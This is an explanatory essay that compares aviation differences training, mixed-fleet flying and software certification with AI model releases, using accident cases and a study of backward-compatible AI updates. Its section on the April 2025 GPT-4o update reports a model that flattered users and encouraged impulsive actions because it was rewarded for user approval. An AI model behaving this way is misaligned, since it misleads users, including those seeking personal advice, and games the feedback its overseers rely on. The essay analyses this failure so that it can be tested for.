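# Aviation differences training and mixed-fleet flying as a precedent for changes of AI model

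## Aircraft versions, pilot ratings and AI model releases

Differences training is the instruction a pilot receives before flying a version of an aircraft that differs from the one they already fly. Airlines need it because manufacturers keep updating designs that sell. They stretch the fuselage, fit new engines, replace the displays and rewrite the software, so an airline that has bought aircraft for twenty years may own several generations of the same design. Often the same pilots fly all of them. When the regulator lets training, checks or recent flying on one version count towards another, the industry calls this mixed-fleet flying. Versions with similar cockpits may have automation that behaves differently.

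People who work with AI tools now face a related problem. When a developer replaces the model inside a product, users who knew roughly what the tool would do can find themselves working with different automation overnight. Aviation has formal procedures for this kind of change. Whether an organisation could adopt them for its AI tools depends on what the procedures do and what conditions they rely on, and explaining both requires a few aviation terms.

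### One rating for eighteen versions

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that develops a later version of an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one, as Boeing has done with its 737. On 3 August 2026 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026), announced an amended certificate for the 737 MAX-7, after what it described as almost a decade of review. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October, as Ryan reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026).

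The pilot's counterpart to the aircraft's certificate is a type rating. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the FAA's guidance on testing new versions of aircraft, defines a type rating as a one-time, permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate. It records that the pilot has completed the training and testing for that type. In the US, pilots need a type rating to fly a large aircraft or any jet. Although the rating is permanent, the pilot must also stay current, which the FAA uses to mean having the experience, within a set period, needed to operate the aircraft and its systems safely.

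A single pilot rating can cover many versions of an aircraft. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the Boeing 737, in a draft revision that adds the MAX 10, lists eighteen related versions on one type certificate data sheet, from the 737-100 through the Classic and Next Generation series to the MAX. A pilot needs the same rating, B-737, for all of them.

A pilot with that rating must still complete differences training before serving on another version of the 737 if the FAA finds that training necessary. *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data* (2021), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), calls such a version a variant. For flight crew, it defines a variant as an aircraft, or series of aircraft, that shares a basic design and a pilot rating with a base aircraft but differs from it enough to require differences or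 familiarisation training. The FAA tends to use "variation" for much the same thing.

The candidate aircraft is the new version under evaluation, and the base aircraft is the version the regulator compares it with. The same aircraft can be the candidate in one evaluation and the base in another. In 2016 the 737-8, the first MAX that the FAA evaluated, was the candidate and the older 737-800 was the base. By 2026 the 737-8 was the base, and FAA evaluators compared the handling of the 737-10 with it. A long-lived rating therefore rests, at least in part, on comparisons between neighbouring versions, so a pilot coming from a much older 737 has more to learn than any one of those comparisons would suggest.

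A new model number is a poor guide to how much has changed for the pilot. In January 2021, FAA evaluators found the 737-8200 functionally equivalent to the 737-8, despite its new designation. In 2025 they reached the same conclusion about a touchscreen unit that replaces an older control and display unit, an equipment change that brought no new aircraft name. They have also evaluated new flight-control software as a change in its own right.

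For automatic landing on the 737, the need for differences training depends on the kind of autoland system rather than the generation of the aircraft. The 737 can carry either a fail-passive system, which leaves the aircraft stable after a failure during the approach but hands the landing back to the pilot, or a fail-operational system, which can complete the landing after a single failure. A pilot who moves between the two kinds needs differences training because the change affects who lands the aircraft after a fault. According to the FAA, the autoland systems on the Next Generation and the MAX are identical, so a pilot who moves between those generations needs no differences training for autoland.

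### Same rating and common rating

US documents distinguish between the *same* type rating and a *common* type rating. Versions of an aircraft under one type certificate have the same type rating if the training differences between them are no higher than Level D. (The FAA grades differences from A to E by how demanding the training and checking must be, so D is the second-highest level.) A common type rating links the ratings of two aircraft of the same make that have different type certificates. The limit is also Level D, but the pilot holds two ratings.

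Pilots may still need a good deal of training to move between aircraft covered by the same rating. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2007), the US government's official journal, that changes to the flight deck put the Boeing 767-400 at Level D relative to the 767-200 and 767-300. The FAA nevertheless allowed credit for training and checking between them.

The Boeing 777 and 787 are an example of aircraft with a common rating. The FAA's *Common Pilot Type Rating between the B-777 and B-787* (2011), a notice to airlines, explains that the two aircraft have separate type certificates but share design features and have similar flight decks and handling. After evaluating Boeing's courses, the FAA found that training and checking at Level D qualified the pair for a common rating. To get the 787 rating, a 777 pilot still had to be current and qualified on the 777, complete at least the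 minimum differences course and pass a partial proficiency check, which tests what differs.

Under the notice, the FAA had also validated the course only from the 777 to the 787, so a 787 pilot could not yet earn a 777 rating by the short route. Direction matters even though the list of differences is the same both ways. A pilot moving to the newer aircraft has to learn what it adds, while a pilot moving back has to do without something they may have come to rely on.

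The same asymmetry appears within the 737 rating. Some MAX aircraft have an Enhanced Angle of Attack system (the angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air). FAA evaluators determined what training pilots need for aircraft with the system, but did not evaluate the move from an aircraft with it to one without. For aircraft without the system, the FAA refers airlines to its existing special training for the MAX.

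### Who proposes, who tests and who approves

The evaluators are a Flight Standardization Board (FSB), which the FAA assembles for a particular aircraft. Its chair is usually an operations inspector already assigned to the certification project. The members may include other inspectors, with engineers, test pilots and human-factors specialists as advisers.

The process begins when the manufacturer applies for a type certificate or a change to one. It identifies a base aircraft, submits a plan for the evaluation and proposes the training it thinks pilots will need. If the manufacturer presents the aircraft as wholly new and asks for no credit for its similarity to an earlier one, the board evaluates a full training course and the aircraft gets its own pilot rating. If the manufacturer does ask for credit, the board has to establish how different the two aircraft are. The FAA says it wants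 the procedure to encourage manufacturers to design related aircraft with common characteristics.

The board then selects pilots to take the manufacturer's proposed training and undergo tests afterwards. For the 737-10 it selected eight pilots from the United States, Canada and Ireland, including two from the FAA. Failing a check during such an evaluation does not affect a pilot's certificate, since the purpose is to test the training.

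In the report it publishes at the end, the board recommends training for a first rating on the type and sets minimum training for differences between versions. By default, the rule for US airlines requires differences training to repeat all of the initial training for the type, except for any subjects, manoeuvres or procedures the FAA finds unnecessary. Formally, then, a manufacturer that wants a shorter course must justify it.

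The airline, which US rules call the operator, then writes its own training programme with the board's report as a guide, and the FAA inspector responsible for that airline approves it. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board (FSB)* page describes the board's published recommendations as material for inspectors to use when approving these programmes.

The local office that oversees an airline adds its own judgment, because it knows how the airline uses its aircraft. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the 767 sets how many recent flights a pilot needs in each cockpit configuration when flying a mix of 757s and 767s. The office may raise that number if the airline's operations differ enough, for instance if some flights are polar or oceanic and others are short domestic ones. The manufacturer knows the design, and the board has watched pilots learn it, but neither is well placed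 to judge how a particular airline will use the aircraft.

In Europe the manufacturer supplies the corresponding material as operational suitability data, which EASA approves once the manufacturer shows that the data meets the specifications. Some of the data is then mandatory for airlines and training organisations, and the rest is recommended.

### New models behind an old name

An AI model is the trained program that produces a tool's answers or actions. The product is the website or application around it, including the menus and brand. A developer can replace the model and leave the product in place. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT, its chat product, on 7 October 2026, according to its dated list of releases, and ChatGPT kept its name. Here, "model release" means any new or updated model that a developer puts into service, whether or not the product takes a new name.

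AI models often have a more exact name than the one users see. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the model with the display name "GPT-5.2 (Pro)" under a longer identifier that includes a date, 11 December 2025. Such identifiers matter to organisations that build their own software on a developer's model. Some of these organisations can pin a version, so that their software keeps using the same model after newer ones appear, until the developer withdraws it. People who only use the developer's application commonly have less choice of version.

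OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 266 days later, on 3 September 2026, the date of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Astra was the fifth successor to GPT-5.2 by version number, counting GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programming, so a new version came out about every 53 days on average.

OpenAI released models faster in the autumn. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became available on 17 November, according to *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, a Russian news report by The Geek. That made six more models, on four dates, in the 75 days after the earlier Astra release. By comparison, the FSB evaluated the five versions in the MAX group, from the 737-8 to the 737-10, over almost ten years.

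The comparison is slightly inexact, because not every model release replaces an earlier one. OpenAI recommends Astra for the most demanding projects and offers Sol as a cheaper model for everyday programming and writing, so some users may never work with every model in the series. A version number also does not measure how much behaviour has changed, any more than it does for the 737-8200. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra noticed a cleaner coding style, more focused tests and fewer rounds of revision. These are presumably improvements, but they also change how the work looks to the person checking it, and a checker who has learned where the old model tended to make mistakes may now be looking for them in the wrong places.

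Industry-wide figures show a similar pattern but need more careful interpretation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index of model capability for roughly a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures measure competition between developers, so an organisation that stays with one supplier will not be affected by every change of leader, though it will be affected by that supplier's efforts to catch up.

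Developers do give customers some help with the change. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family*, published on 2 October 2026, contains advice for startups on choosing among the models and adjusting their prompts (the instructions they write for a model) and other working material. Two further releases had followed by mid-November. A startup with this guide is in roughly the position of an airline that has only the manufacturer's suggestions, with no board to test them on pilots or set minimum training requirements, and no inspector to review the airline's own programme.

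That may be enough for a tool that drafts letters, but it is less clearly enough when a mistake could have serious consequences and the user has learned over months when to trust the tool. The practical question for both pilots and users is what they must be told, taught or tested on when the automation they know is replaced.

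## How habits learned on one version cause errors on another

A pilot who has flown one aircraft for years reaches for the right switch and looks at the right part of the display by habit, which leaves attention free for the weather and the approach. On another version of the aircraft, most of those habits still work but a few do not. Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on a later task "transfer". Positive transfer helps with the later task, while negative transfer occurs when a habit learned on one system causes an error on another. Differences training leaves out whatever the two versions share, so it makes sense only if positive transfer is large and the training addresses the habits that no longer fit.

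### Why similar systems are risky

*The PCATD's Role in the Cognitive Processes of Flight Training* (Combs, 2001) describes positive transfer as giving a familiar response to something new that resembles the old. For example, a student who has practised in a flight simulator may do better in the real aircraft. Negative transfer occurs when a new situation resembles an old one and prompts the old response, but the correct response has changed.

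Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens, who studied the problem in airline pilots in 2005, compared carrying habits from one aircraft to another to changing keyboards and finding an important function key in a different place. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), an aviation safety briefing, reprints their account. Lyall and Wickens expected the most trouble where the displays and circumstances are alike and the required actions are nearly the same but have very different consequences.

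A small difference can therefore be more dangerous than a large one. A pilot in a wholly unfamiliar cockpit has no habits to follow and must look before acting, but in a cockpit that seems familiar, the pilot may act out of habit, with nothing on the panel to prompt a check. The number of differences between two versions is a poor measure of the risk.

Landing is a good example because the relevant difference between models is hard to see. Just before touchdown, the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare, and times this partly by the view outside. The shape of the windows and the distance between the pilot's eyes and the wheels vary between models, so a pilot who waits for the view familiar from one aircraft may flare too late in another. Pilots therefore have to learn the flare again for each model.

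In a passage from *Human Factors in Flight* that the PRISM briefing also reprints, Frank Hawkins expected pilots of modern, highly automated airliners to have little difficulty in routine flying but to have problems in abnormal and emergency conditions. That seems right, since an emergency leaves less time to check a first impulse, and pilots seldom practise the correct response outside a simulator. If so, a few months of uneventful flights on a new version are weak evidence that a pilot has unlearned the habits of the old one.

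Hawkins applied the same reasoning to cabin crew. He argued that for crew who work on several aircraft types, keeping emergency equipment in the same place on each may matter more than choosing the best place. The smoke from a fire on a DC-9 that landed at Cincinnati in 1983 was so thick that nobody could have seen where the equipment was. Crew in such a cabin have to find equipment from memory, which only works if the equipment is in the same place on every aircraft they work on.

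*The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989), a paper on the ratings described in the previous section, warns that some flight-deck differences raise workload and reduce crew performance. But it also says that pursuing a shared rating can delay new technology, including technology that improves safety. An airline therefore cannot assume that the version most like the old one is the safest to buy.

### Pilots who returned after six months

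Lyall and Wickens wanted to know how often negative transfer affects pilots who fly two related aircraft. They examined what they called a worst case, in which a pilot flies only one type for six months and then has to fly the other with no refresher training on it. Approved mixed-fleet programmes at the time typically allowed a gap of only about three months.

They analysed the differences between the two aircraft, then selected the tasks they thought most likely to produce negative transfer, including engine failures and missed approaches (when the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away). They could trace worse performance to the aircraft the pilot had been flying in only a small proportion of these tasks, though more tasks were affected after the longer delay. They concluded that mixed-fleet flying was "quite feasible" with these two aircraft.

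Lyall and Wickens's statistical method makes that result more reassuring. Researchers usually set a strict threshold for calling a difference real, to avoid mistaking chance for an effect. Lyall and Wickens used a more lenient threshold and noted that the conventional one would have hidden many of the differences they found. This is sensible in a safety study, because overlooking a real hazard may do more harm than investigating a false one. It also means that a few of the effects they reported may have been chance.

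The pilots' difficulties came largely from procedures. The two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which led to different procedures for a missed approach. Lyall and Wickens believed that harmonising these procedures would remove most of the variability in the part of the study that tested manoeuvres. Pilots had also confused several operating limits, including the crosswind limit and the altitude for disengaging the autopilot, and Lyall and Wickens recommended harmonising those too. These changes would not require redesigning a cockpit.

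It is less certain how far the result extends to other aircraft. The two types came from one manufacturer and had many similarities in design and procedure, which Lyall and Wickens gave as a reason for the low error rate. Similarity means that many of a pilot's habits still work, but it also makes the few that don't harder to notice. The study suggests that the benefit can be much larger than the harm, provided someone has looked for the habits that no longer work.

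Another project from the same year looked for the exceptions. In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, Lyall and New (2005) examined the Boeing 767-400 and the Boeing 777. They sorted vulnerabilities by what might happen if a pilot got the task wrong, selecting those with potentially critical consequences for further testing and passing those with minor consequences to the people who would write the procedures and training. They then followed pilots in a longitudinal study and used video to examine the potentially critical items.

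An analyst with two sets of manuals can find hundreds of differences, too many to test pilots on them all. Sorting the differences by consequence first reserves the expensive tests, in which people are filmed performing the task, for those where a mistake would matter most. But the sorting depends on the analyst's judgment, so a dangerous difference that looks minor on paper may never be tested.

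Evidence from everyday flying is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. In *Managing Risks in Diverse Fleet* (2025), an article from the US business aviation association NBAA, the safety specialist Norman Gionet described an operator of both Gulfstream and Falcon jets, whose cockpits differ completely in layout and philosophy. He said that flight-data monitoring often detects departures from standard procedure in such operations. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, consulted air display pilots and found potential for negative transfer between types and categories of aeroplane. Neither source gives an error rate to compare with that of pilots who fly a single type.

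### The wrong indicator at Houston

On 22 November 2004, a Gulfstream III business jet, N85VT, left Dallas before dawn to collect former President George H. W. Bush in Houston, where the airport was in dense fog. The pilots planned an instrument landing system (ILS) approach, in which radio signals guide the aircraft along a fixed slope to the runway.

On the pilots' displays, the glideslope indicator shows whether the aircraft is above or below the slope, and the fast/slow indicator shows whether it is above or below a target speed. *Crash During Approach to Landing* (2006), the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, describes the two as the same colour and about the same size. Each had a pointer moving over a rectangle, although the pointers had different shapes. The fast/slow indicator was always visible, but the glideslope indicator's side of the screen stayed blank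 until the pilots had selected a valid ILS frequency.

Before a Gulfstream crashed in Houston, its pilots had the wrong frequency active. The first officer said they were high on the glideslope and then that they were on it, when the aircraft was about 700 feet below it. Investigators reasoned that he could not have been looking at the glideslope indicator, because it would not have been on the screen. They believed the pilots had been following the fast/slow indicator instead, according to AIN's *Cockpit setup implicated in Houston Gulfstream crash* (2006), a trade press report.

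The crew discovered the frequency error when the aircraft was at about 900 feet, still 800 feet below the glide slope. Less than a minute later, the aircraft hit a light pole about three and a quarter miles from the runway. Both pilots and the flight attendant died.

The case for negative transfer is based on the positions of two indicators. N85VT had the glideslope indicator on the left and the fast/slow indicator on the right, while the diagram in the NTSB report shows the opposite arrangement. If the pilots were used to the arrangement in the diagram, they would have looked to the right for the glideslope on N85VT and seen the fast/slow pointer, which also moved and was about the size and colour they expected.

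The pilots' recent flying makes this plausible. The captain had about 1,000 hours in the Gulfstream II and III, but he had flown N85VT for only one hour in the previous six months. The first officer had about 1,700 hours in the two models and had flown N85VT for about 18 hours in the previous eight months. Each had a Gulfstream III type rating and about 19,000 total flight hours, but neither the rating nor the total showed how familiar they were with N85VT's display.

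There are other explanations. The two indicators looked alike, so a pilot who had never flown another aircraft might have confused them too. The captain had also been awake since about 2.20 that morning, according to his wife. But the investigators found no earlier case in their accident database of a crew confusing another instrument with the glideslope indicator. If the resemblance alone were enough to cause the mistake, one might expect more such cases, although the database contains only mistakes that ended in an accident.

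The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor and cross-check the instruments, according to the official finding reproduced on the pilots' website Code 7700. It listed the late selection of the ILS frequency and the failure to follow company approach procedures as contributing factors, and did not blame the difference in layout. The investigators' account of the mistake is at most consistent with negative transfer, and their finding of cause concerns the checks that should have caught it.

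The aircraft's ground proximity warning system could call out "glideslope" when the aircraft flew too low on the approach, but only if the pilots had selected a valid ILS frequency. The wrong setting therefore removed the correct indicator and also disabled one of the alarms that might have revealed the mistake.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

Fifteen years earlier, a change of version had contributed to another crash. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade fractured in the left engine of British Midland Flight 092, a Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast. The pilots shut down the right engine, which was working. The damaged engine failed as they approached East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

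The pilots had come from earlier versions of the 737, and neither had trained in a simulator with the 737-400's new electronic engine displays. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined why they chose the wrong engine. The captain had smelled smoke and thought it was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which suggested the right engine, given what he knew of the air-conditioning system. The investigators observed that this reasoning might have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but it was flawed on the 737-400 because the left engine supplied some of the cabin's air.

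The captain also said that he rarely looked at the engine vibration gauges because he had found them unreliable on other aircraft. On this flight, the left engine's gauge was giving a correct warning. He had carried over a judgment about which instruments to watch, which is easier to leave out of a list of differences than a switch that has moved.

In this case the official report went further than the NTSB's report on Houston by tracing part of the crew's reasoning to other aircraft. But the investigators did not list the change of version among the factors that contributed to the wrong response. They cited vibration, noise and smell that were outside the pilots' training and experience, and found that the crew acted too soon, before taking in the engine instruments. They also noted that the noise and shuddering stopped when the pilots throttled back the right engine, which persuaded them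 that they had found the fault.

Official findings of cause may not show how often negative transfer contributes to accidents. Learmount and Phelan, in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*, an article from the early years of mixed-fleet flying, reported Boeing's view that there was no evidence that switching between types had ever caused a serious accident. Boeing sold the aircraft, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Its claim also depends on what investigators count as a cause. If an old habit leads to an error and the crew fails to catch it, the report may record only the failure to catch it.

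It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame negative transfer too readily, because a search through the pilots' careers after a crash will probably turn up an earlier aircraft that worked differently. The two accidents show how negative transfer can happen in service, while the Lyall and Wickens study is a better guide to how common it is, at least for one pair of aircraft.

### Losing the sense of a normal number

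Flying several versions may also cause a problem that doesn't come from any particular habit learned on an earlier aircraft. On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340-500 were preparing to fly from Melbourne to Dubai. The first officer entered the aircraft's weight as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop that calculates take-off speeds and engine power. The captain checked the figures and did not notice the error.

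The crew tried to take off with settings meant for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The nose did not rise as expected, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit a light and several antennas before climbing away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, whose findings the PRISM briefing reprints, asked why the calculated speeds had not seemed wrong to the crew.

The bureau's answer was partly that take-off figures reasonable for one variant may be unreasonable for another. A pilot who moves between variants would need to learn the normal range for each, and the available guidance on mixed-fleet flying did not explain how. The bureau wrote, cautiously, that mixed-fleet flying "appears" to make it harder to build up such rules of thumb, and noted that crews in earlier accidents had also failed to spot unreasonable figures. The finding concerns the pilot's ability to recognise the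 typing error afterwards. The error itself had nothing to do with a change of aircraft.

### When an AI model starts to make different mistakes

People who work with an AI system also learn which kinds of case it handles well and which it handles poorly, and they check its work accordingly. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to that knowledge when a developer updates the system.

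One example is a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for those patients when she should not.

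To test this, the researchers built an online game and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play it. In each round, a player saw an object, such as a blue square, and an AI partner called Marvin recommended labelling it defective or not defective. The player could accept the recommendation or give up the chance of a reward to get a perfect answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

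The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects better, only when to trust Marvin. At first it was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a rule that players could discover, such as being wrong about everything that was both blue and square. The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent.

One group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for instance. Another group received an update that introduced errors where Marvin had been right. The compatible update improved the team's performance. The team with the incompatible update did worse than it would have with the older, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn a new rule.

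We can work out why from the game's payoffs. The table below shows a player's hypothetical earnings over 100 objects, not the experiment's results. It assumes that all 15 of the updated Marvin's errors fall outside the old error area in the incompatible case and inside it in the compatible case.

| What the player does | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an incompatible update |
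|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows the old rule for when to trust Marvin | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Accepts every recommendation | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Knows the new rule perfectly | n/a | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a player who follows the old rule still avoids the 20 objects that used to cause trouble, although Marvin now gets them right. The player accepts the other 80 and loses heavily on 15 of them. Someone with no experience of Marvin who accepted everything would earn five times as much. Under these assumptions, the player's experience is a handicap, as the captain's distrust of vibration gauges was at Kegworth. A player who learns the new rule earns only 20 cents more than an expert player earned with the old Marvin.

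Players in the experiment did adapt, and their performance stabilised again. People at work might adapt more slowly. Players saw what their choice had earned after every round, whereas a doctor may not learn for weeks whether a prediction was right, and may never learn about some errors. The penalty for wrongly trusting Marvin was four times the reward for rightly trusting it, which made new errors especially damaging. With milder penalties, a more accurate update could be worth having even if it surprised people.

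The task was also much simpler than most work with AI. Marvin chose between two labels, and its errors followed a short rule based on features that players could see. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn such rules more easily when the rules are short and the errors are consistent. If a system's errors are more irregular, its users may never learn so exactly when to trust it. An update would then make less of their knowledge wrong, but they would also find it harder to notice that the pattern of errors had changed.

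The experiment dates from 2019, before chat assistants came into general use. It shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, and explains why. It cannot be used to estimate how much a lawyer or programmer loses when a developer replaces the model inside a current assistant. That loss would depend on how much the user had relied on the old model's pattern of errors and how easily they could check the new model's work.

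The researchers tested whether real updates introduce new errors, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. For each dataset and each of two machine-learning methods, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second model was better in every case, but it was right on only 40 to 76 per cent of the cases the first had got right, depending on the data and method. The increase in training data was very large, so the figures for a routine update may be different, but these results are a reason not to assume that a better model will be right wherever the old one was.

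Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty that applies only to cases the old model got right:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight the old model's successes receive. In the researchers' tests, a moderate weight made updates more compatible without much loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, making updates more compatible reduced accuracy more noticeably. The developer then has to choose between an improvement that users must learn to work with and a familiar system that gives up some of the improvement, much like the choice that the 1989 paper on type ratings described for aircraft.

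## Approving a software change before it reaches users

A developer can train a new model to keep most of the old one's successes, but someone still has to decide whether a particular update is fit to release. Aircraft manufacturers make that decision in a fixed order. They classify the change, establish which regulations apply, work out what else it could affect and retest all of that before they give airlines a numbered version to install.

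Suppose a manufacturer wants to save fuel by changing the software that calculates when an airliner should begin its descent. With the new version, the aircraft would stay high a little longer and then come down more steeply. The change might take only a few lines of code, but pilots would notice it on every flight.

### Minor, major and significant changes

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), classifies a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Software adds no weight, so its classification depends mainly on reliability and operational characteristics. Correcting a spelling mistake in a maintenance message would probably be minor. The later descent is hard to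 call minor because it changes how the aircraft flies.

According to the FAA, the company that holds the type certificate must decide whether a change is minor or major. It has some incentive to choose "minor", because some companies can approve minor changes before sending the FAA any supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has complied.

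The applicant also has to know which edition of the rules to meet, since standards may have tightened after the FAA first approved the aircraft. Under what regulators call the changed product rule, the change must by default meet the rules in force on the day of the application, but there are wide exceptions. An applicant may use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". The applicant may also use them for areas the change does not affect, or where meeting the newer rules would be impractical or add little safety.

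A change can be major without being significant. The later descent would probably be such a change, because it alters how the aircraft operates but not its basic design. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider earlier design changes. Otherwise, a manufacturer could turn an old design into a very different aircraft through a series of changes, each small enough to be approved under the old rules. The certification of the 737 MAX later showed that this requirement does not guarantee a sound decision.

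### Tracing what a change affects

For the software itself, most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it uses DO-178C, it must follow every applicable part of the FAA's guidance.

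The standard is based on requirements, which are written statements of what the software must do. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that developers must be able to link every line of code to a specification. In the descent example, engineers would rewrite the requirement for when the descent begins, then change the linked code and its tests.

They would then do a change impact analysis to find what else might behave differently. AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, distinguishes the parts a company changes from "affected areas", which it doesn't change but which may behave differently as a result (AIA, 2022). For example, the software that predicts fuel use and arrival time may use the calculated start of descent. Its code would not change, but it would receive different numbers, so engineers would need to test it again too.

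The FAA expects the analysis to identify the extent of the modification, its effects and the tests that will show the software still does its job. The company runs those tests and summarises the analysis results in its certification documents. It must also check how the existing software has behaved in service, and it needs a plan to resolve any open problem reports that could affect safety.

The work needed to approve a software change depends on how serious a failure could be. Safety engineers assign the software a level, and Level A, the most demanding, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The differences levels for pilot training use the opposite order, from Level A, which means reading a notice, to Level E, which means training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft. A correction to Level A software that pilots would barely notice could therefore need the most rigorous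 engineering but only Level A training.

An earlier approval covers only uses that are no more critical than the software's level allows. For instance, a company that developed software to Level 2 under the 1985 edition of the standard can reuse it where the aircraft needs Level B, C or D, but not Level A. The distinction is also useful for AI tools, since tests that justify using a model to draft letters may not justify using it to check prescriptions.

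After approval, the new software needs a part number that staff can verify after loading it. The FAA also expects protection against corrupted or partial loading, and against anyone accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. Maintenance staff record the installation, so the airline can establish which version was on an aircraft on a given day. This matters when investigators want to know what automation a crew was using.

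### What software tests leave to pilots

All of this work compares the software with its requirements. Engineers can show that the aircraft begins its descent at the new point and that the fuel prediction is still correct, but their tests will not show whether a pilot who expects the old descent will decide that the automation has failed and take over. Software that meets a poor requirement may still confuse the crew.

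The Flight Standardization Board's tests with pilots address that problem, even when the only change is new flight-control software. In 2025 the FAA added human-factors considerations to the board's process, in response to a law Congress passed after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

An AI developer cannot link lines of code to requirements as the software engineers do, because nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. The developer trains the model, then tests what it does. These tests can miss a fault that users notice within days, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

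### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within a week. It explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published almost immediately, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both accounts are OpenAI's own and neither includes the test scores, but they are unusually frank about a decision the company got wrong.

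The fault was sycophancy, meaning the model tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for users' mental health, since many had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI updates a model by training it further on examples of good responses and then rewarding it for responses that score well on several measures, called reward signals. It tests many adjustments separately before combining them in one model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

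Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its shorter account, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

Change impact analysis is meant to catch side effects of this kind. Engineers can trace which parts of an aircraft program use the start of descent, but they have no comparable way to trace how a reward signal affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore had to test the combined model, and was likely to find a new fault only if one of its tests was suited to revealing it.

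OpenAI used four kinds of test before the release.

| Test | What OpenAI examined | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared sets of tasks, including maths, coding and chat | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing | How the model seemed to experienced staff who spent time using it | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide | No release test specifically tracked sycophancy |
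| A/B test | How a small number of users responded to the new model compared with the old | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may produce responses that evaluators prefer but that are no better. A test that measures whether people are pleased will therefore make sycophancy look like an improvement.

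The hands-on testers came closest to catching the problem, although they did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers' impressions were vague, but even a vague complaint from people who know a system well is a good reason to look further before releasing it, although a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little.

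OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and that rule could have prompted a test. Under DO-178C, developers must link requirements to tests as well as to code, so a review would reveal any untested requirement. An AI developer cannot trace every part of a model's behaviour to a line of code, but it can check that each rule in its specification has at least one test.

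### Withdrawing the update

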